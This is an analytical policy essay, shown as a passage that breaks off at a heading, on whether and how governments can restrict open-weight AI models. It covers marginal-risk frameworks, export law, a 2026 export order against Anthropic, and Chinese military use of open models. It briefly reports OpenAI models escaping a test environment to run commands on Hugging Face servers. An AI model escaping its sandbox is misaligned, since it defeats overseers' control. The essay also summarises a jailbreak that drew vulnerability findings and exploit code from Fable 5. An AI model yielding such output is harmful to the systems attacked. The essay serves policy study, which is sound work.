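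The advantage doesn't last long, though. US government evaluators found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July they judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. Control at the frontier can therefore provide some months before an open-weight equivalent appears. Chip controls may explain part of that gap, but these comparisons can't show how much.

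A rule against publishing weights would also change little at the leading American companies, which already keep their best weights private. The developers most likely to publish a dangerous capability are a few months behind those companies, and many of them are Chinese. Slowing them down means limiting their access to chips, or stopping them from stealing weights and distilling American models. A US review could affect them only indirectly. MacCarthy suggests making compliance with US safety rules a condition of selling any model in the American market, and using that as leverage in talks with Beijing.

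The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a way to avoid driving users away. American laboratories would get antitrust protection to cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This could keep businesses on tested models, and it would address much of the worry about American influence. It wouldn't do much about criminals, who can use whichever model suits them, wherever it was made.

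The reply would be stronger if Beijing also held back its best models. Shivam writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that China's draft export controls cover a small top tier, including models with at least two trillion parameters. If the final rules apply to published weights, two governments could together control most developers near the frontier.

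## The case for leaving release unrestricted

Two governments acting together might hold back most developers near the frontier, but defenders of open release doubt that the benefits would justify the restriction. Restricting a model takes it away from all its honest users, who far outnumber the criminals, and prevents harm only when a criminal can't find a substitute. If search engines, older models and ordinary hacking tools already provide most of the help a criminal would get from the model, restricting it prevents little harm.

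Most people who favor unrestricted release allow exceptions. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* proposes that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. Anyone seeking a restriction would have to prove the risk to a minimum level of confidence. So the argument depends on measuring how much danger a release adds.

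### How to measure what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a way to do this. Most of the 25 authors worked at universities or non-profits, but a few worked at companies with a stake in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Their framework has six steps, which they try out on the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities:

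1. *Name the threat.* The analyst specifies who would do what, and with what resources. "Cybersecurity" is too broad, because finding a flaw in a program is a different task from writing malware. In the example, lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to search software for flaws.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* Attackers could already do a lot without open models. They had long used fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
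3. *Describe the existing defences.* Companies run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* In early 2024 the authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here, because a provider can't easily tell an attacker from a company checking its own code.
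5. *Ask how easily defenders could respond.* Language models had already helped one popular fuzzer test more code. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. *State the assumptions.* The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

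Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in this case. They applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people and reached the opposite conclusion. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the tuned version, people with no expertise can run it on a laptop. Victims had already suffered clear harm. Even so, Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to keep image models out of circulation, and recommended acting against the tuned versions and the platforms that spread the images. A high marginal risk therefore doesn't by itself justify restricting general-purpose models, since another intervention may work better.

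The authors checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their framework and found six incomplete. Those six had not shown that open models increased the danger, but their gaps don't prove them wrong or show that the danger is small. The authors add that their method can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

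*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Tse and colleagues find that most current evaluations don't systematically compare a model with existing tools.

### What NTIA concluded in 2024, and what has changed

In July 2024, NTIA (2024) advised the US government to watch for risks from open weights but not to restrict the models then available. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered three options: restricting weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, or accepting openness. NTIA chose monitoring because there was too little evidence on marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. A ban would also have made it harder to gather better evidence.

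NTIA's *Recommendations* describe monitoring in which officials would choose one or more indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator, and list possible responses in advance. As a hypothetical example, an indicator might be the share of known software flaws that a model can exploit without help. If that share passed the threshold, officials would consider requiring a licence for releases or patching government systems faster.

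NTIA wanted officials to test closed models carefully, because their abilities usually appear in open models later. It called this delay the "policymaking runway". The 2026 US review of closed models therefore has some value for open ones too, provided that officials use what they learn. NTIA also warned against relying on a model's size. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the government's definition of a potentially dangerous model, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

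The agency admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor or respond to many of these risks, and that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases.

The 2024 finding is now out of date. A leading open model at the time was Meta's Llama 2, a family that Kapoor and colleagues estimated would cost about $6 million to train on rented machines. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had chained together several previously unknown flaws during a test, escaped the test environment and run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

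The incident involved OpenAI's closed models, and The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* put Kimi K3 well behind the leading Western models on cybersecurity. Still, the incident casts serious doubt on the assumption that better models would leave the balance between attack and defence roughly unchanged. Anyone who repeats the vulnerability analysis today needs new evidence and can't rely on the 2024 answer.

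### Who argued for openness in summer 2026

Kimi K3 also led US officials to threaten sanctions and consider curbs on Chinese open models. On 22 July, 179 startups objected in a letter to the Trump administration, sent through the new Little Tech Association. They wrote that cutting them off from models available abroad would protect the big companies and "function as a tax on intelligence", Hürriyet Daily News reported. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* reports that they asked for targeted safeguards instead.

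The startups have an obvious interest, because many of them build products on these cheap models. One member, Suhail Doshi, predicted that a ban would immediately put hundreds of companies out of business and force startups to pay more to providers such as Anthropic (The Standard, *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration not to ban Chinese open-source*). The prediction about higher prices is more plausible than the one about closures, since many firms could presumably switch to an American open model.

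Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed two days later. Its first signatories included Nvidia, Meta and Palantir, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google and OpenAI. The signatories accept that open weights carry real risks but oppose a ban, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because a few closed models would become single points of failure.

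The signatories also have plenty to gain. AI News points out that Nvidia and Dell sell more equipment when more organisations run their own models. The Decoder notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and that many backers want to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites a *New York Times* report that those two companies were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. OpenAI nonetheless signed the letter, while Anthropic did not. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had taken no part in talks with the administration about a ban. Nearly everyone on both sides would profit from the policy they recommend, so their motives are a poor guide to who is right.

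David Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, warned that the United States will lose the AI race if federal agencies must approve American models before release, because "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". He favours letting companies innovate without permission while the government addresses particular risks. Axios reads this as a reply to Anthropic, which had proposed giving the government power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks may be right about the race, but his argument applies equally to harmless and dangerous models, so it can't show that misuse is unlikely.

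In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an essay on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) argues that the companies providing access to models can often stop abuse most cheaply because they see accounts, payments and patterns of requests. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout thinks better account security would deal with this sooner than a ban on open models would.

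That is a good response to distillation, but a poor one to misuse by somebody who runs a downloaded model at home. For that problem, Stout mainly proposes better defence, which he thinks requires open models.

### What a restriction would cost

The best evidence for his view comes from the attack on Hugging Face. The company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's guardrails failed to identify its requests as defensive. It then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", according to Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning, in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Jernite is hardly neutral, because Hugging Face hosts open models and signed the industry letter, and he co-wrote the 2024 framework. But the problem he describes is real, because a closed model that refuses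 dangerous requests will sometimes refuse to help the victim of an attack.

A provider could fix part of this by approving trusted defenders in advance. Hugging Face would surely qualify, but the thousands of small organisations that attackers also target might never apply. Stout adds that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, whereas free local models could check messages for phishing or search logs for signs of intrusion. But a small model may be enough for that work, so this argument is a weaker reason to publish the most capable models.

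Open models also put downward pressure on prices. Kimi K3 outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one general ranking at roughly 40 per cent lower cost, according to Axios. The wider effect on competition is harder to establish. Kapoor and colleagues described the economic benefits as largely undocumented and doubted that open models would make the chip market less concentrated. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found it unclear whether open releases help or hurt competition. Supporters of openness who demand firm evidence of harm are therefore relying on some benefits that lack firm evidence themselves.

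Dependence on a few providers became a practical worry in June, when Anthropic switched off two models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported a warning that such shutdowns would lead customers to avoid American models in critical work. DoorDash, which signed the industry letter, plans to keep its most sensitive tasks with a US provider and move routine analysis to much cheaper Chinese open models. No provider can switch off a copy on DoorDash's own servers, but the company would still rely on a Chinese developer for the next version. Senator Cotton's office proposes barring federal contractors from using Chinese models, but it also wants the United States to build competing open models.

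Nearly all these harms come from broad bans. If a government held back one unusually dangerous model for six months, startups and most defenders would still have the existing models. The case for openness is therefore much stronger against a general ban on Chinese models than against a narrow rule for a few releases.

### When small steps add up

If developers judge each new model only by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of models already available, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the frog that supposedly fails to notice slowly heating water.

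As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.5 per cent without any open models, and each release raises it by a tenth.

| Releases so far | Chance of an attack per year | Compared with the previous release | Compared with no open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 8 | 1.1% | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 16 | 2.3% | 1.1 times | 4.6 times |
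| 24 | 4.9% | 1.1 times | 9.8 times |

A rule that allows any release that raises the level by no more than a tenth would allow all 24, but a rule that caps the level at twice the original would block the eighth.

Some developers judge a new model's risk against a baseline that changes over time. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, a standard that Özcan and colleagues call "a moving target". The next developer could then count gpt-oss among the existing models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies don't consistently specify whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that if one company weakens its safeguards, it could lead many others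 to do the same at once.

This objection counts more against current practice than against the original framework. In their second step, Kapoor and colleagues ask what the risk would be without any open models. That baseline is fixed, so the comparison would detect the whole rise in the table. NTIA's thresholds could also detect it, if officials set them in advance and didn't raise them with each new model.

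The moving comparison is still the right one for deciding whether to withhold a particular model. If an equally capable model is already on Hugging Face, withholding another prevents almost no misuse. A fixed comparison could therefore show that the total danger is intolerable even though no single developer can reduce it. A limit would have to cover the first model to reach each new level of capability, whoever makes it. Tse and colleagues recommend something similar, reserving the most intensive testing for open models that are more capable than the best closed models.

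The rise in the table isn't inevitable, because defences can improve too. If better defences cut the risk by a tenth after every release, the chance of an attack after 24 releases would be about 0.4 per cent, slightly below where it began. Unrestricted release is safe in the long run only if defences keep up, which is more likely for browsers than for hospital equipment or vaccines.

The industry letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That approach works fairly well for fraud, where banks and police can learn from the early cases, but the first demonstrated harm from an engineered pandemic could be millions of deaths.

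## Whether export law can keep published weights from hostile states

In the United States, export law is the obvious tool for keeping a model from hostile states. It has long been used to control machine tools and missile parts, but it has a much shorter record with files that anyone can download, and regulators have mostly chosen not to control those. Even so, people on both sides of the argument over restrictions often assume that a government could keep a model from its adversaries if it wanted to.

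### Why published information falls outside the rules

The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information somebody needs to develop, make or use a controlled item. Emailing a controlled design to an engineer in Shanghai is an export. Showing it to a Chinese engineer in California can also be an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export, because the rules treat the information as if it had gone to the engineer's home country.

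Section 734.7 excludes most published information and software from the regulations. "Published" means available to the public without limits on further distribution, as with a library book or a file on an open website. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, traces the exception to First Amendment values of free access to information. The exception also has a practical basis, since stopping one person from mailing a textbook to Tehran achieves nothing if buyers there can order it themselves.

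If an American company wants to send a model's weights privately to a Chinese military laboratory, the US Commerce Department can require a licence and refuse to grant it. But the regulations no longer apply once the company publishes the same files on Hugging Face, where that laboratory and every other military can download them. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to guarding a factory whose blueprints are online, and calls the problem "effectively unsolvable".

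Export law cannot keep models already in circulation from hostile states, but it could restrict the release of future ones. The exception for published material is only a regulation, and the government has narrowed it before. Since 2020 the Export Administration Regulations have kept control over files posted online that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun. The Bureau of Industry and Security could write a similar clause for weights above some level of capability, and an American company would then need a licence before publishing them. But the clause would bind only developers within reach of American law, and somebody would challenge it in court.

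### The Diffusion Rule left published models alone

BIS once wrote an export control for model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips but also added model weights to the control list under Export Control Classification Number 4E091. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the entry covered the parameters of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The count included fine-tuning. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any user in any country, with exceptions for low-risk destinations and for approved users who met security conditions.

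That threshold was high for the time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The entry would not have covered either model even if its developer had kept the weights private.

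Published weights were exempt whatever their size, and BIS (2025) described the entry as a control on "closed-weight" models. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the entry also excluded any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one, so the threshold would rise as developers published larger models. If somebody had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, American companies could have exported the private weights of any model trained with fewer without a licence.

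The exclusion reflects marginal-risk reasoning, since there is little point in guarding a private model that is weaker than one everybody has. But the number of training operations is a crude measure of a model's strength, and the exclusion let whoever published the largest model, presumably including a Chinese developer, set the limit for everyone else.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* did address theft and foreign training. It set security conditions for storing advanced weights in places with a high risk of diversion. These conditions may have been its most useful provision against a hostile state, because a state that wants private weights will try to steal them rather than apply for a licence. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad, and it told cloud companies to treat requests from customers from certain countries for computing power as a warning sign if the customers wanted to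 train a model large enough to fall under 4E091.

None of this took practical effect. BIS (2025) gave exporters until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, and officials did not enforce it. BIS issued the formal rescission only on 15 November 2026, in a rule mainly about remote access to chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) noted three days later that the new rule would take effect on publication in the Federal Register, which had still not happened.

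### Fable and Mythos, June 2026

When the Commerce Department decided in June 2026 that a model was too dangerous for foreigners to access, its export control list had no working entry for model weights.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

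The two sides disagree about what followed. David Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that Anthropic refused, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said the jailbreak enabled a working cyberweapon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

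On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public rulemaking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving two of its models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours.

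On 13 June a competitor, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as a model that businesses could use across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, present this and two other releases as responses to the order. Z.ai can't have trained a large model overnight, though, so the order probably affected the marketing and perhaps the timing.

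The order also met resistance in Washington. In a letter to the department on 18 June, members of Congress called it a significant new use of export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company that had lost access, asked a federal court to throw the order out (The Next Web, 2026).

By then Anthropic and the government were holding daily talks. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He wrote that the department had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed, among other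 things, to actively look for and address security risks, according to DW. Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. However, the filter also flags more harmless coding requests.

Anthropic also tested whether other models could do what Fable had done. It found that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. But if the result is right, the order made two models unavailable to everyone because of a capability that a Chinese model already had.

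### Why the order would fail against downloaded weights

More than three days passed between Fable 5's release and Lutnick's letter. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which takes half a day to download at home, one person could have downloaded it six times before the letter arrived.

The letter would still have bound Anthropic, which could have deleted its own files and asked Hugging Face to do the same. But Anthropic could not have switched off copies that other people had already downloaded. Restoring access to a list of trusted organisations would have been pointless, because organisations off the list would never have lost it. The new filter would have worked only on copies whose users chose to install it, and foreign spies would have been unlikely to do so.

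A second obstacle is legal. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have argued that section 734.7 took them outside the regulations. Harvard Law Review suggests that the company could plausibly have used this exception even for its hosted models. The argument would be much stronger for files that anyone can download.

In other respects the law suits weights better than it suits hosted access. An export of technology requires somebody to hand it over. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. Someone who only sends prompts to a hosted model never sees its weights, code or architecture. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as receiving it, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

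Commerce could reply that users can distil a hosted model to extract some of its abilities. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules on deemed exports already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, such as information needed to build hacking tools. That might justify blocking those answers, but it is harder to see how it justifies blocking every answer to every foreigner, unless filters fail to catch the controlled ones.

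So in June the government used its weakest legal theory on the kind of model it could most easily control. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the courts may never rule on the theory. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use of controlled technology, but it has not become law. The bill would settle some of the doubt about hosted models but would not affect published weights.

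### The precedent of encryption

The United States has tried before to keep software from foreigners. In the early 1990s it put strong encryption on the Munitions List, along with weapons, so anyone sending it abroad needed a licence.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, which the export rules treated far more leniently than software. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

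Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, but first he would have had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026). A federal judge ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech. That November President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, which had far fewer restrictions. A federal appeals panel sided with Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. In January 2000 the government loosened the rules again and let people post encryption source code online if they notified officials.

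SAN credits the 1996 decision with pushing Clinton to act. Software companies had also been lobbying him, because they could generally sell only weakened encryption abroad while foreign competitors sold full-strength versions. The weakened encryption was still a security risk in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could force many websites to fall back on it and then easily break it.

Much of the experience with export controls on encryption applies to published weights. Copies of encryption software crossed borders faster than officials could act, foreign suppliers filled the gap, and the rules mainly burdened people who obeyed them. But encryption mostly protects its users, so its spread did a great deal of good that offset the loss to American spies. A model that can find and exploit software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders.

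Frontier models also have fewer potential suppliers than encryption did. A good mathematician with a computer could write an encryption program from published papers, so the government could never have found everyone able to write one. Training a frontier model takes a data centre full of chips, which few organisations have. A government therefore has a better chance of stopping the release of a frontier model than it had with encryption, but about the same chance of stopping its spread after release.

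### Are weights speech?

Bernstein's case was about source code, which programmers write partly for each other to read, whereas nobody reads weights. Printing the weights in a book, as was done to export PGP's source code, would not work because Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill 2.8 billion pages at a thousand numbers a page.

Several lawyers conclude from this difference that the First Amendment gives weights little protection. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Critics said SB 1047, a California safety bill, would make it harder to distribute weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech objection to the bill "quite weak", though its authors disagree about whether the bill was good policy.

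Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they are made of. A restriction would then face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means.

The courts haven't decided. The withdrawn Bernstein opinion has no legal force, although judges have often cited it, according to a history of the case in Lawfare. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code deserves First Amendment protection. But it said the government may regulate what code does under a more lenient test, if the rule serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

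If judges treated weights in this way, the result would probably depend on which other models were already available. The government could make a strong case for restricting a model that was far better than any published one at finding flaws in power grids. But if Moonshot had already published an equivalent, officials would struggle to explain what the restriction achieved.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any system for licensing them to include First Amendment protections regardless. This seems wise, because a court that considered weights speech could strike down a licensing system that assumed they weren't.

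The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. It held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to keep a film off the screen, and carry the burden of proof there. Lutnick's letter met none of these standards. It applied "until further notice", and he did not say why the restriction was needed. A similar letter forbidding a company to publish weights would be easy to challenge in court. A system that gave officials 30 days to decide, and then required them to persuade a judge, would be much harder to challenge. The government might have to show the judge secret evidence about what the model can do, but courts have procedures for that.

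The First Amendment limits what the US government can restrict, so it mostly matters to American developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish from China and can ignore an American licensing rule without a constitutional argument.

### What Chinese military researchers did with Llama

Developers can also set their own conditions. Meta's terms for Llama banned military, warfare and espionage uses, but Chinese military researchers used the model anyway.

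In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper that six Chinese researchers had published that June. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They had fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model, into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering questions about military operations. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not say how they had measured performance.

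ChatBIT may not have been very useful. The researchers fine-tuned it on only about 100,000 military dialogues, and Joelle Pineau, then a head of AI research at Meta, doubted that so little data could have added much. Reuters could not confirm the system's capabilities. Still, the researchers had the weights, and nobody outside China could stop them from trying again with more data.

Meta called the use unauthorised and could do little else. It could have declared the licence void and sued, but the defendants would have been Chinese military researchers, probably in a Chinese court. Even if Meta had won, it could not have checked whether the researchers had deleted the files.

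Days after the report, Meta said it would let American defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, use Llama for national security. Until then, they had needed an exception to Meta's ban on such use. A company like Lockheed employs lawyers to make sure it follows licences, so the ban had probably restrained American contractors more than the PLA.

Export law would not have stopped ChatBIT either. The Diffusion Rule exempted published weights such as Llama 2's, and without that exemption the model would still have been far too small to be covered. Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter version on two trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a six-hundredth of the rule's threshold. A threshold low enough to cover it would also have covered a huge number of harmless models.

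### The PLA turns to DeepSeek

Since early 2025 the PLA has had good Chinese models. A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the PLA and related bodies. Reuters could not verify the count.

That October Reuters published its own review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown off a military vehicle that it said could carry out support missions autonomously using DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours.

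In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help in improving models that the Chinese military later used. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Moolenaar also acknowledged there had been no public sign of military use when Nvidia gave the help.

This evidence shows more about what the PLA wants than about what it has. Tenders list what the military wants to buy, patents describe ideas that may not have been built, and the claim about 48 seconds comes from the system's developers. None of it proves that DeepSeek has made a Chinese unit more effective in the field. But it shows military buyers asking for a Chinese model by name, which makes sense, since the models are good, work well in Chinese and come from companies that the government can pressure.

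DeepSeek's licence terms have mattered no more than Meta's. The licence for the original DeepSeek-V3 banned military use "in any way". In 2025 DeepSeek moved to the MIT licence, which has no such ban, but the PLA would hardly have felt bound by the earlier ban.

American control of published weights would now do very little to restrict China. If no American company had published a model since 2025, the PLA would still have DeepSeek. It would have lost some useful material for comparison and experiment, and Chinese developers would have had fewer American models to learn from.

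### What a licence can do to a state

Export licensing works when people have to apply for a licence and fear the penalty for not applying. This describes American companies well, but not foreign intelligence agencies, which can download a published model through a front company or from a home connection. American export law therefore affects hostile states mainly by changing what Americans do.

| Situation | Can US export law reach it? | Likely effect on a hostile state |
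|---|---|---|
| An American company sends private weights abroad | Yes, for instance through an "is informed" letter | Large, unless the state steals them |
| A foreigner uses a hosted American model | Disputed | Large, because the provider can cut off access |
| An American company publishes weights | Not under the present exception, which BIS could narrow | Removes one possible supplier |
| A foreign army already has a copy | No | None |
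| An American helps that army adapt its copy | Yes, in many cases | Deprives it of some expertise |
| A Chinese company publishes weights | Hardly, apart from limits on the chips it trains on | Little or none |

Officials are most likely to overlook the fifth row. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what Americans may do for certain foreign users, including the military-intelligence services of China and Russia, even when the product involved is not controlled. An American engineer who fine-tuned a published model for one of these agencies would need a licence, although the agency could download the model freely. Khawam's idea of controlling services therefore has some legal basis, whether or not weights count as exports. The restriction would matter little to China, which has plenty of engineers, but it could matter to a state that has few.

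States without strong developers of their own also gain the most from published weights. Iran and North Korea would find it very hard to train anything like Kimi, but they can download it. If American law stopped American companies from publishing weights, these states could still use Chinese models, as Russian businesses do with DeepSeek through MWS Cloud. The restriction would therefore hold them back only when it blocked a model that no Chinese company had matched, and only until Moonshot or Z.ai published an equivalent.

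## Whether outside pressure can stop China or the UAE from releasing models

Restricting American releases achieves little while Moonshot and Z.ai keep publishing equivalent models, so the US government has pressured the Chinese developers themselves. The best test of that pressure is Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put it within one generation of the American frontier. Within a week US officials had accused Moonshot of misusing American technology and threatened sanctions, but Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

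### What the White House alleged

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the main accusations. He wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules bar from sale to Chinese firms. He said it had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. He also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Kratsios further claimed, according to Singh in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*, that Moonshot had built an internal system to distill American models at scale without detection.

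Moonshot denies the distillation allegation. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It has not disclosed which chips it trained on (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House about the remedy and wanted the United States to embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it, but his position isn't evidence of whether Moonshot had the chips.

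The dates limit how much Fable can have contributed to K3. Anthropic offered Fable 5 from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had roughly eighteen days of access before it announced K3. That is far too short for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model of this size acquires its general abilities, but long enough to collect answers for post-training, which later improves the model at particular tasks. So Kratsios could be right about the distillation, but most of K3's ability must have come from other sources, possibly including older American models.

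The accusation about chips covers two acts with different legal standing. Buying GB300 servers without a licence would clearly be a violation. It is much less clear whether renting time on chips in Thailand would be, because BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. When BIS wrote a rule on remote access in November, it included statements about the legality of earlier rentals of this kind. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls those statements contestable in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

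### Sanctions and the Entity List

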